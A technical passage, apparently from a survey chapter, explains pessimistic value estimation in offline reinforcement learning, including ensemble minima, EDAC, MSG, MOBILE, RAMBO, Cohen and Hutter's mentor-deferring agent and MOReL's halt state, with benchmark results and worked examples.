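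### The ensemble minimum as an implicit bound

A designer can train N value networks and use the lowest prediction instead of subtracting a multiple β of the spread. If the predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is m − c(N)·σ, where c(N) increases with N. Raising N therefore makes the estimate more conservative, as raising β does.

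| Networks | Expected distance of the minimum below the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 500 | 3.04σ |

The distance grows very slowly. Going from 100 networks to 500 adds about half a standard deviation.

The minimum protects only against errors on which the networks differ. Suppose the prediction of network j is the true value plus a shared error e plus its own error εⱼ. The lowest prediction is then the true value plus e plus the lowest εⱼ, so the shared error remains in full. If the four scores in the earlier table were the spreads of the networks' own errors, taking the minimum over ten networks would lower C's expected value only from 4 to 3.54, although its true value is −2. For C to fall below A, the minimum would have to lie 15 standard deviations below the mean, which would take about 10⁵⁰ networks. The same limitation applies to minima over reward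 models for language models and to RAVL, which uses minima over value networks with truncated rollouts.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested how well the minimum works without any other safeguard. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside two value networks and uses the lower prediction. Their version, SAC-N, only adds more value networks. It learns from the recordings without a dynamics model, so any errors the policy exploits are in the value networks.

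On Hopper's medium data, SAC with two networks had a normalized score of 0.8, while SAC-N needed about 500 networks to reach 100.3. Averaged over 18 datasets, SAC scored 16.2 and SAC-N 84.5. CQL, a leading method that directly lowers the values of actions outside the data, scored 73.7 in the same study. SAC-N also chose actions farther from the recorded ones than CQL did, so staying close to the data does not fully explain its scores.

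An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to uncertainty that a smaller ensemble can miss. The networks agree near a recorded action because training fits them all to the same targets. If their slopes with respect to the action are also nearly the same, the policy can change the action in some direction without the predictions diverging, so the spread and the penalty both stay small. With few networks, such directions may remain even when the average disagreement seems large enough.

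Their remedy, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that pushes the networks' slopes apart at recorded actions. It scored 101.6 on the same Hopper data with fewer than 50 networks, and 85.2 on average. The difference between EDAC and SAC-N was larger on a set of 5,000 recorded steps in which a person controls a robot hand to align a pen, where EDAC scored 52.1, plain imitation 25.8 and SAC-N 9.5. However, the extra term makes the networks disagree in every direction around the data, whether or not their predictions there are wrong, so it removes this type of blind spot but also penalizes some accurate predictions.

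### Shared targets can reverse the penalty

SAC-N and EDAC compute one pessimistic target from the whole ensemble and train every network toward it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that this common design can make value estimates too high. It compares the design with training each network toward a target based on its own value estimate for the next state, and subtracting the ensemble's spread only when the policy needs a value.

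The problem arises from the way networks generalize. For example, if a straight line is fitted through targets at x = 0 and x = 1, its prediction at x = 2 is twice the second target minus the first. If pessimism lowers the first target by 3 and the second by 1, the prediction at x = 2 rises by 1. The supposed lower bound then ends up above the estimate without pessimism, unless the ensemble's spread at x = 2 is large enough to cancel the rise. This could not happen if a table with a separate entry for each state replaced the network, because lowering one state's target would never raise another's value.

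Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the effect for infinitely wide networks and check it with linear models on small random problems. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the calculation would diverge. In 221 of the runs, the penalty became a bonus for at least one state and action. The simulations show that the reversal is easy to produce, but with 25 steps per dataset and 60 inputs per model, they don't measure how common it is in practice. When each network has its own target, the final bound cannot exceed the ensemble's mean, though the mean may itself be too high.

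The difference was large on AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only near the goal. In the recorded data the robot takes other routes, so the agent has to combine parts of several. With 64 separately trained networks and a bound 8 standard deviations below the mean, MSG scored 72.6 on one of the largest mazes, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier result cited in the MSG paper. Versions with shared targets failed on these tasks, whether they used the minimum or subtracted the spread.

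On the simpler running and hopping tasks, a shared minimum over 4 networks did as well as MSG, but with 64 networks it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues found that shared minima work well on similar data, but they chose the number of networks separately for each task. A number that suits Hopper may make the estimates far too pessimistic on other tasks.

When the recordings came only from an expert, or when small deviations could make the robot fall, MSG often needed, in addition to its ensemble, a term that lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that networks trained without examples of poor actions cannot predict how poor those actions are. Penalizing the ensemble's spread more heavily cannot replace the missing examples. Ensembles that save compute by sharing most of their layers between members, like those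 in the robot simulator, also failed on AntMaze under most settings.

### Penalties on the Bellman target

MOPO penalizes uncertainty about the next state even if all the candidate states are equally good. MOBILE (Sun et al., 2023) instead penalizes uncertainty about the Bellman target r + γQ(s′,a′), which the value estimate is trained to match. It draws several next states from the learned dynamics model, computes the target for each and subtracts a penalty based on the spread of the targets. If the model is uncertain where a robot's foot will land but the value network assigns every landing point the same value, the penalty is zero, even if the network is wrong and the landing points differ in value. VIPO uses inconsistency in the value function to train the dynamics model itself.

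Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that a penalty estimated from a few samples is noisy. MOBILE uses ten samples. For normally distributed targets, a standard deviation estimated from ten samples is typically off by about a quarter, and reducing that error to 5% would take around 200. Their method, MOMBO, avoids sampling by calculating how each layer of the value network changes the mean and variance of the predicted next state, which gives an approximate mean and variance for the target.

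Removing the noise made learning faster but did not improve the final policies. Final scores averaged over twelve D4RL datasets were 79.5 for MOMBO, 79.8 for MOBILE and 67.6 for MOPO. The average score during training, which is higher for methods that learn quickly, was 70.5 for MOMBO and 67.7 for MOBILE.

The theorem of Jin and colleagues requires each penalty to be at least as large as the error it is meant to cover. Akgül and colleagues also measured how often this held at the steps of ten evaluation episodes. Some of the results are below, with the normalized scores for comparison.

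| Dataset | Error covered: MOPO | MOBILE | MOMBO | Score: MOPO | MOBILE | MOMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 14% | 85% | 61% | 31.7 | 31.3 | 25.4 |
| Hopper medium | 4% | 41% | 55% | 62.8 | 103.6 | 104.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2% | 3% | 17% | 92.7 | 105.1 | 104.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 2% | 16% | 38% | 85.4 | 88.3 | 86.4 |

The theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error everywhere at once, with high probability. None of these three penalties comes close, and each was smaller than the error on average on every dataset. MOBILE still reached expert level on Hopper's medium-replay data, where its penalty covered the error 3% of the time, so the guarantee cannot explain these scores. A penalty that ranks actions usefully can produce a good policy even if it is much too small to be a bound, but there is then no guarantee against exploitation on a new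 task.

Using one setting for several tasks is also a harder test than tuning it for each. Akgül and colleagues gave all three methods the same penalty weight on datasets that mix data from a random policy with a small share from a better one. When the better policy supplied 1% of the data, MOMBO averaged 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9. The data were also poorer, so the shared weight alone does not explain the lower scores.

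### UNIQ and the limits of calibration

Conformal calibration sets a scale from the data. The designer holds out some examples, measures the errors on them and picks a threshold that only a chosen fraction of the errors exceed. Errors on new examples drawn in the same way then exceed the threshold at no more than that rate, whatever the distribution of the errors.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies this to IQL, an offline method that learns values only from recorded actions. UNIQ holds out a fifth of the data and computes |r + γV(s′) − V(s)| for each held-out step, which measures how much the value estimates at successive states disagree. It then divides the ensemble's spread by q̂, a high quantile of these numbers. Where the resulting score is high, UNIQ gives the best recorded outcomes less weight in the value estimate.

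This makes tasks with different reward scales more comparable, but the spread is still not a confidence bound. The conformal guarantee covers the held-out quantity on steps drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. It does not cover the ensemble's spread or the steps a new policy would take. As Upadhyay notes, q̂ is a single scale factor for the whole task and gives no guarantee for any particular state.

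UNIQ also subtracts κ times the unscaled spread from the value of the next state, and the calibration does not set κ. In a test on four datasets, κ = 1 scored 77.4 on Walker2d's medium data but 13.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data, where κ = 0 scored 58.1. The main experiments therefore vary κ by task. In the same test, varying κ raised the average score to 59.4, from 57.7 with κ = 0 everywhere. That gain is too small to interpret, since each result comes from one run and two runs listed with κ = 0 differ by 8 points on Walker2d. The 44-point drop on Hopper is much larger than that difference, and it shows that a multiplier that works on one task can do very badly on another. Upadhyay names automatic selection of κ as the next step.

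### When pessimism is the right bet

Choosing the action with the highest lower bound is not always best, even when β is correct. Xiao and colleagues studied bandits, problems with a single choice among k actions, where the dataset holds a fixed number of noisy trials of each action. They compared rules that choose the action with the highest lower bound, the highest estimate or the highest upper bound. The upper-bound rule is optimistic because it favours actions that little is known about. They found that all three rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has a much smaller worst-case regret.

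An example with two actions helps explain this. The first has 10,000 trials and a true value of 0.5. The second has one trial, and its true value is either 0.9 or 0.1. With noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.05, the pessimistic rule takes the first action about 99% of the time if the second is worth 0.9, and loses nearly 0.4 on average. The optimistic rule takes the second action about 99% of the time if it is worth 0.1, and loses the same amount. One trial gives too little information for any rule to do well in both cases.

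Each rule suits different datasets. Pessimism does well when the data contain many trials of at least one good action, even if the other actions were rarely tried. Optimism does well when there is a good action and the data contain many trials of every action worse than it, because any rarely tried action is then likely to be an improvement. Taking the highest estimate is safe when both conditions hold. In simulations with 100 actions, the pessimistic rule had the lowest regret when the data came from a policy that mostly chose the best or tenth-best action. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret when the data contained few trials of the best actions and many of the others.

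The condition for pessimism is easier to meet than the condition for optimism. If five of ten actions, picked at random, have unlimited trials and the other five have one each, the pessimistic rule has the better regret guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases, because the optimistic rule has the better guarantee only when the five well-recorded actions are exactly the five worst. With two actions, one of them well recorded, each rule has the better guarantee half the time. Continuous control is closer to the ten-action case, since a robot has infinitely many possible actions and no dataset can rule out all the bad ones.

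Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem. Pessimism is nearly optimal, and the other two rules are not, under a standard that allows more regret where the best action's value is hard to estimate. This is consistent with the theorem of Jin and colleagues, whose bound is also loose when the data contain little information about the best policy. But a pessimistic agent can meet this standard while missing a good action that the data barely cover, and someone who wants to improve on poor recordings may care most about finding such actions.

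In An and colleagues' results, extra pessimism did not always help. On HalfCheetah's random data, ordinary SAC with two networks scored 29.7 and SAC-N scored 28.0. On recordings of the robot's entire training up to expert level, the scores were 86.8 and 84.5. On HalfCheetah's expert data, however, two-network SAC scored −0.8 and SAC-N scored 105.2. In the bandit analysis, pessimism helps most when the data contain many good actions and almost no bad ones, as expert recordings do.

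## Planning against the worst plausible world model

Lower confidence bounds allow for an error in each estimate. A designer can instead keep a set of complete world models that fit the evidence, and choose the plan whose worst result across those models is best. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved that an idealized agent that plans this way eventually does at least as well as a human mentor, and that enough pessimism makes it unlikely to cause events that have never happened before. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, built a practical version from neural networks, which scored well on the D4RL benchmark. Penalties and dataset constraints are also forms of worst-case planning, each over its own set of models. None of these methods gives a guarantee unless its set allows for how the real environment behaves.

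### Cohen and Hutter's agent

The agent starts with a countable collection of world models. Each gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent also starts with a prior probability for each model, and after every step it uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a posterior probability, which is higher for models that predicted the observations well. It then chooses its next action as follows:

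1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a coverage level p.
2. It values each plan by its expected return in the worst of the kept models, and picks the plan with the highest such value.
3. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds its own plan's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

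Suppose there are three models and two plans, and the mentor is worth 6 in every model. The example ignores the random margin and uses a wider range of values than Cohen and Hutter's 0 to 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Plan X | 10 | 8 | −100 |
| Plan Y | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With p = 0.85, the agent keeps the first two models, whose probabilities total 0.9. Plan X is worth at least 8 in both, more than Y or the mentor, so the agent runs X. With p = 0.95, it keeps all three models. X is now worth −100 in the worst case, which makes Y the best plan at 5. The mentor is worth 6, so the agent defers to the mentor.

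At the lower coverage level, the agent accepts a 10% chance of losing 100. It would make the same choice if model 3 put X at −1,000,000, because the cut-off excludes that model. An agent that averaged over all three models would value X at −1.6 and choose Y. Planning for the worst case over a truncated set can therefore be less cautious than averaging over all the models, when the cut-off excludes the model that predicts the danger.

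If the agent kept every model in a rich enough collection, it would always defer. For any action, the collection would contain a model in which that action leads to disaster, so every plan would have a worst-case value of zero.

### The two guarantees

The first theorem shows that, for any p between 0 and 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. As long as the mentor might still earn noticeably more, the agent still defers occasionally and sees the results. Models that predict those results badly lose probability and drop out of the kept set, so the remaining models come to predict accurately what the mentor's behaviour would earn. The agent could then copy the mentor, and it chooses another policy only if its worst-case value is at least as high.

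The agent can do better than the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. At every coverage level, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

The second theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Imagine a model that matches the real environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, this model has predicted everything as well as the truth has, so no evidence can count against it. If it is in the kept set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds something better or defers. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

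1 − (1 − p)/w,

where w is the prior probability of the model with the zero rewards. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it.

This can require a coverage level very close to 1. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs 1 − p to be at most 0.00000001. Events with w below 1 − p get no guarantee, and a designer who has not thought of an event cannot calculate its w. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can help, because the evidence raises the probability of the true model and of its copies with zero rewards. But a higher p lowers the worst-case values, which makes the agent defer to the mentor more often, and the first theorem gives no bound on how long that lasts.

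The theorem also applies equally to accidents and welcome surprises. A sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing either before the mentor has. This makes the agent overly conservative, but the first theorem limits how much reward it loses in the long run, because it eventually earns at least as much as the mentor.

Both theorems assume that the collection includes the true environment with positive prior probability, that the mentor's policy is among the mentor models, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The safety theorem also needs the collection to include the copies with zero rewards. The assumption about the true environment is mild if the collection contains every computable environment, but then the agent's calculations are intractable. Using five neural networks instead makes the calculations easy, but none of the networks will be exactly right. Without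 the true model, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that predict the observations best, and these may all be wrong in the same place.

### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

An offline agent has no mentor to call on and cannot list every plausible model. Rigter and colleagues start from a set of models that Uehara and Sun had proposed in theoretical work. A model belongs to the set if its predictions for the recorded states and actions are, on average, close to those of the best-fitting model. For other states and actions, it can predict anything. If the real dynamics are in the set, which happens with high probability under the theory's assumptions, a policy's worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on its real return.

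RAMBO approximates the worst model with a second round of training. It first fits an ensemble of networks to the data, then alternates between improving the policy and changing the networks to minimize

η × (the policy's value in the model) − (log-likelihood of the recorded steps).

The first term makes the model less favourable to the policy, and the second keeps it consistent with the data. To lower the policy's value, the program makes next states and rewards less probable when they are better than the value network predicts, and more probable when they are worse. This is ordinary policy training in reverse, applied to the model. The weight η on the first term must be small, or the model stops fitting the data.

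Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a problem whose state is a single number and whose reward equals that number. Actions range from −1 to 1, but the recordings contain only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary learned model predicted the highest reward for actions near 1, and the policy chose such an action. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the model predicted low rewards outside the recorded range, and the policy chose about 0.3, the best recorded action. The adversary removed the exploitation without an uncertainty score, but it would have lowered the value of an action near 1 in the same way even if that action had been the best.

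RAMBO also introduces pessimism gradually, which can help training. In another one-step problem, the best recorded actions were worth 1.5 on average. RAMBO scored 1.49, compared with 1.41 for COMBO, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions from the start. COMBO's policy sometimes got stuck at a good but not optimal action because the values around it were too low for training to move the policy to a better one.

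### Where the adversary helped

On the twelve D4RL running and hopping datasets (v2), RAMBO's normalized score averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL and 34.5 for MOPO with its original tuning method. Without the adversary, RAMBO averaged 57.9, so the adversary seems to add 11 points.

That average combines very different results for the robots. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings for each dataset and reported the best. On four of the twelve datasets, the best setting had η = 0, which means no adversary. They also give the scores for every setting, so we can compare η = 0.0003 with η = 0 at the same rollout length of five steps. The table averages the four datasets for each robot.

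| Robot | With adversary | Without adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 72.7 | 44.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 69.6 | 68.3 |
| Walker2d | 42.7 | 58.6 |

The adversary improved the score on all four Hopper datasets and lowered it on all four Walker2d datasets. Walker2d results vary a lot between runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain. In Hopper, staying close to the data is often enough to avoid falling, so the gains there may have little to do with choosing a good worst case.

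RAMBO did poorly on AntMaze, averaging 11.2 over six mazes. MOPO and MOReL scored zero on all six, while IQL, which uses no dynamics model, averaged 63.0. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based agents may be too aggressive there and hit the walls.

They also tested choosing among the three settings without the simulator, by taking the one with the lowest and steadiest value estimates. The average score on the running and hopping tasks was 65.5, only 3.4 points below that of the best settings. This result fits the earlier finding that a high predicted return is often a sign of exploitation.

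It is hard to control caution by adjusting the weight η. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues varied it on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026). Settings from 0 to 0.005 gave similar value estimates, but at 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates became extremely negative, and at 0.1 training collapsed. The researchers attribute this partly to the set of models, which places no limit on how bad the model can become outside the data.

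Their own method, ROMI, limits the worst case to states within a radius ξ of each recorded next state. It finds the lowest value among those states and trains the model to predict next states with about that value. A larger ξ makes the model more pessimistic in a controlled way. ROMI scored significantly higher than RAMBO overall. But it applies this rule only at recorded states and actions. Elsewhere, where exploitation is most likely, it relies on the network to generalize the pessimism.

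### A soft penalty as a softened worst case

MOPO's penalty changes the reward instead of the model. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) gives a framework that connects the two approaches. In a robust decision process, an adversary picks the dynamics from a fixed set, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst dynamics in that set. In a soft robust decision process, the adversary can pick any dynamics, but a penalty on the adversary for departing from a reference model is added to the agent's return. If this penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the soft robust process becomes the robust one.

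A common charge is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adversary's distribution P′ over next states is from the reference distribution P. The worst case then has an exact formula and a simple approximation:

min over P′ of { E_P′[V] + α·KL(P′‖P) } = −α log E_P[exp(−V/α)] ≈ E_P[V] − Var_P[V]/(2α).

The last expression is the average value minus a penalty for the variance of the value. A smaller α penalizes the adversary less for departures and makes the variance penalty larger.

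Suppose the reference model gives a 90% chance of a next state worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0. The mean and the variance are both 9. With α = 10, the adversary raises the chance of the bad state to 23%, and the softened worst case is 8.41, close to the 8.55 given by the variance penalty. With α = 1, the adversary makes the bad state almost certain, and the softened worst case is 2.30, while the variance penalty gives 4.50. A strong variance penalty can therefore be much less cautious than the softened worst case it approximates.

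An appendix to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses this formula to connect soft penalties like MOPO's to robust decision processes. Its reference model is the real environment, so the variance in the formula comes from real randomness. In a deterministic environment, such as the D4RL robots, both that variance and the penalty are zero. The derivation accounts for uncertainty about the dynamics only in its last step, which replaces the unknown real dynamics with an ensemble whose variance includes the disagreement between networks. The penalty is based on the variance of the next state's value, which makes it closer to MOBILE's penalty than to MOPO's.

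The KL penalty can also leave blind spots. It is infinite if the adversary gives any probability to an outcome that the reference model rules out, so the adversary can make a predicted fall more likely but cannot add a fall that no network in the ensemble predicts.

### An in-dataset constraint as a worst case

Some offline methods, including IQL, bootstrap only from actions in the data. The same appendix proves that an idealized version of this rule also gives a worst-case value over a set of models. Every model in the set agrees with the data on recorded pairs of state and action. For any other pair, the agent enters a halt state, and the adversary can choose any reward from −r_max to r_max. The worst choice is −r_max at every step, which totals −r_max/(1−γ), or −100 when r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. No state can have a lower value, so the agent has no reason to prefer an unrecorded action to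 a recorded one.

The proof assumes the recorded pairs are known exactly, so the constraint gives no protection against noise in the recordings. It also needs a clear distinction between recorded and unrecorded pairs. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so in practice a network classifies which pairs are close enough to count as recorded.

### One family with different sets

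The goal under all of these rules is to find the policy with the best return after an adversary has changed the model. The rules differ in which changes the adversary can make and what penalty those changes carry.

| Rule | What the adversary can change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | The whole world model | It must be one of the most probable |
| RAMBO | Next states and rewards | The model must still fit the recordings |
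| Soft penalty | Probabilities of next states | Larger changes cost more |
| In-dataset constraint | Rewards after unrecorded actions | No reward below −r_max |

Worst-case methods also differ in whether errors can combine across steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the common assumption that the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, which makes the calculation easier. Suppose one model predicts rewards of 0 and then 1, and another predicts 1 and then 0. Either model alone gives a total of 1, but an adversary that can switch models between steps can reduce the total to 0. Cohen and Hutter define their agent using a single worst model for the whole future, but the algorithm in their appendix takes a new minimum at each step, which can be more pessimistic.

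Calling a rule a worst case does not make it safer. A soft penalty with λ = 5, for example, scores an action by its worst case over all rewards within 5u of the prediction. For action C in the first section's table, the lowest reward in that range is 2.5, far above the true reward of −2.

An in-dataset constraint avoids this problem for unrecorded actions by assigning all of them the lowest possible value, including any good ones. To accept the good ones, a designer has to assume something about where the model generalizes correctly, and the recorded data alone cannot confirm that assumption.

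## A halt state beyond a threshold: MOReL

In MOReL, the agent treats the learned model as correct where the uncertainty score is below a threshold and enters a halt state everywhere else. Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, in *MOReL* (2020), proved a limit on how far such an agent can overestimate a policy's return, but at a typical discount factor the limit is almost as wide as the range of possible returns unless the model is extremely accurate. Their experiments are better evidence that the halt state reduces exploitation. On a simulated robot it removed most of the exploitation, although the strictest threshold gave a worse policy than having no halt state. The reward in the halt state also matters, because an agent that loses reward at every ordinary step may seek out a halt state that gives zero reward.

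### Known and unknown pairs

The method has four steps:

1. Train a dynamics model on the dataset.
2. Build a detector that labels each pair of state and action as known or unknown. A pair is known if the designer can guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions over next states is at most α.
3. Alter the model. Known pairs keep their predictions and rewards. Every unknown pair leads to the halt state, which pays −κ at each step forever.
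4. Train a policy in the altered model with any suitable algorithm, starting if desired from a policy that imitates the recordings.

Kidambi and colleagues call the altered model a pessimistic decision process. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes MOReL as the canonical method of this kind.

A state-action pair counts as known if the designer can guarantee that the model is accurate there, even if the pair is missing from the data. The detector may also label a pair unknown when the model is in fact accurate there. The survey *Offline Learning for Planning* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020) describes MOReL as steering the agent towards areas that the recording process would probably have sampled. That description fits a detector that labels most pairs far from the data unknown, but the definition also allows detectors that label more of them known.

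When the model wrongly predicts that a fallen robot is upright, a halt state works better than a soft penalty. If the uncertainty of the recovery step exceeds MOReL's threshold, the agent collects none of the later rewards for walking, however large they are. A false alarm also stops the agent from collecting rewards it could really have earned.

The halt state exists only in the model. If the trained policy chooses an unknown action on a real robot, nothing stops the robot, so the only protection is that the policy has learned to avoid such actions.

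### How much exploitation the theorem allows

The theorem takes rewards between −Rmax and Rmax and sets κ = Rmax. The halt state is then worth −Rmax/(1−γ), the lowest value possible. Let J(π) be a policy's real expected return and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the pessimistic process. Then

Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) + start + tolerance

Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − start − tolerance − caution(π).

| Term | Formula | At γ = 0.99 |
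|---|---|---|
| start | 2Rmax·d₀/(1−γ) | 200·d₀·Rmax |
| tolerance | 2γRmax·α/(1−γ)² | 19,800·α·Rmax |
| caution(π) | 2Rmax·E[γ^T]/(1−γ) | 200·E[γ^T]·Rmax |

Here d₀ is the total variation distance between the real and estimated distributions over starting states, and T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. If it never reaches one, γ^T is zero.

The first inequality limits exploitation. It has no caution term because a halt state with the lowest possible value can never make a policy look better. The tolerance term remains because the agent uses the model's predictions at known pairs, including their errors.

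With α = 0.01, the tolerance is 198 Rmax, while returns span only 200 Rmax, from −100 Rmax to 100 Rmax. A policy that never leaves the known pairs could therefore earn nearly the maximum return in the pessimistic process and nearly the minimum in reality without contradicting the theorem.

Part of this comes from a simplification in the proof, which the appendix to *MOReL* (2020) sets out. The proof runs one policy in the real environment and in the model, and matches their random outcomes as far as possible. At each known step the two runs separate with probability at most α. Once they have separated, their rewards can differ by 2Rmax per step, so the total difference is at most

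2Rmax · Σₜ γᵗ(1 − (1−α)ᵗ).

For α = 0.01, this sum is 99.5 Rmax, about half the simplified figure and still half the possible range. The chance that the runs have separated reaches 63% after 100 steps. Lowering the tolerance to about 2 Rmax, or 1% of the range, requires an α of 0.0001.

These limits describe the worst case, in which every separation leads from the best possible future to the worst. Most errors are milder, but training a policy in the model favours errors that most increase the predicted return.

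The definition of a known pair also fits the benchmark robots poorly. The robots move deterministically, so any prediction error, however small, gives a total variation distance of 1, as in MOPO's bound. Applied literally, the rule would send every imperfectly predicted pair to the halt state.

### The price of caution

The caution term limits how much reward the agent can lose, relative to the best policy, by refusing to enter unknown territory. If the best policy enters it at step 10, the term is 181 Rmax. At step 100 it is 73 Rmax, and at step 500 only 1.3 Rmax, because discounting shrinks rewards that late to almost nothing. A halt state therefore loses little reward when the model is reliable along the first several hundred steps of the best path. If the best path needs an unfamiliar movement near the start, the theorem does not rule out losing almost all of the reward.

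The full guarantee limits the gap between the learned policy and the best one to the planning algorithm's error, plus twice the start and tolerance terms, plus the caution term for the best policy. At α = 0.01, the doubled tolerance term is 396 Rmax, about twice the largest possible gap. Lowering α shrinks this term but makes more pairs unknown, so the best policy reaches an unknown pair sooner and the caution term grows. More data can reduce both terms.

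Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid this kind of loss in every problem. They use a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. The recordings show a step forward from the first state, a step back from the second, and how to collect the reward at the end. They don't show which action leads forward through the middle, so any policy learned from them can wander for an extremely long time. The unavoidable loss grows with the horizon at the same rate as the loss allowed by MOReL's guarantee, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. At γ = 0.99 the two bounds differ by a factor of about 37, which leaves room for better methods even in hard problems, and more room where the model happens to generalize correctly, as it does for action B in the first section's table.

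### Four networks and a threshold

In the implementation, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and score each state-action pair by the largest distance between any two of their predictions. A pair counts as known if its score is below a threshold. The score measures disagreement, so it misses errors that all four networks share, and a score below the threshold does not guarantee that the model's error is within α.

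MOReL sets the threshold at the average disagreement on the dataset plus β standard deviations. The researchers tried values of β in steps of 5, from zero up to the value at which the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the data. Instead of using a halt state that gives a reward of −κ at every step forever, the program ends the rollout with a single negative reward. This reward is 50 below the lowest reward in the dataset for Hopper and 100 below it for Ant. The researchers chose settings by running policies in the true simulator.

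The appendix to *MOReL* compares different thresholds on Hopper, each a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset. In this test, the program ended a rollout with a reward of zero when disagreement exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic process | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
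| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halt state | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without a halt state, the model overestimates the policy's return by 846. A threshold of 5 cuts the overestimate to 218, and a threshold of 1 eliminates it and gives the highest true return. Lowering the threshold below 1 makes the policy worse without preventing any more exploitation. At 0.1, the true return is 42% lower than at 1, and lower than with no halt state.

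Some of that loss occurs because the policy is hard to train. *MOReL* notes that ending rollouts suddenly causes jumps in the rewards and dynamics, which can make training slow or noisy. An agent under a strict rule may therefore fail to find good behaviour that the rule permits.

A designer without the simulator would see only the predicted returns in the middle column, which are highest with no halt state. Choosing a threshold by predicted return would therefore select the policy that exploits the model most, and choosing a penalty weight that way has the same problem. The largest disagreement in the dataset can be computed without the simulator and would have been an excellent threshold here, but this is one test on one robot.

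### Results on the simulated robots

The main experiments used four simulated robots, with five datasets of about a million steps for each. One of the five came entirely from a partly trained policy. In the other four, that policy supplied 40% of the steps, a noisier version of it supplied another 40%, and random actions made up the rest.

MOReL had the best average return in 12 of the 20 settings: all ten on Hopper and Ant, and two of the five on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it trailed the best baseline by 3% to 8% in every setting. That baseline was whichever of twelve earlier methods did best on each dataset, based on results that other researchers had tuned for each random seed. MOReL used the same hyperparameters across seeds, so the comparison somewhat favored the baselines.

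The pattern is similar on D4RL. MOReL scored lower than the original MOPO on all four HalfCheetah datasets, averaging 40.3 against 48.3, but much higher on Hopper. Its overall lead over MOPO across the twelve datasets disappeared when other researchers retuned the soft penalty.

The bodies may differ because a fall ends Hopper's episodes. Li and colleagues, who trained agents on wrong rewards, illustrate the effect with a small grid where the recordings stop early whenever the agent touches lava. A pessimistic agent avoids places where the recordings run out, so it avoided the lava and reached the goal even when all its rewards were zero or reversed. HalfCheetah's standard task doesn't end early in this way, so staying near the data helps less there. Li and colleagues recommend testing offline methods with wrong rewards as well as true ones, to show how much of a score comes from staying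 within the data.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in the same kind of learned model without a halt state. These policies often did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on tasks such as Hopper and HalfCheetah their true returns could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. With the halt state, returns rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic process never substantially exceeded the true one, although the theorem allows much more exploitation than this. The halt state also means the designer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment, which would be hard to identify without the real environment.

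The halt state could not make up for poor data. The table gives the true returns of policies that MOReL trained on recordings of random actions and on recordings of the partly trained policy.

| Body | Random data | Partly trained data |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker2d | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

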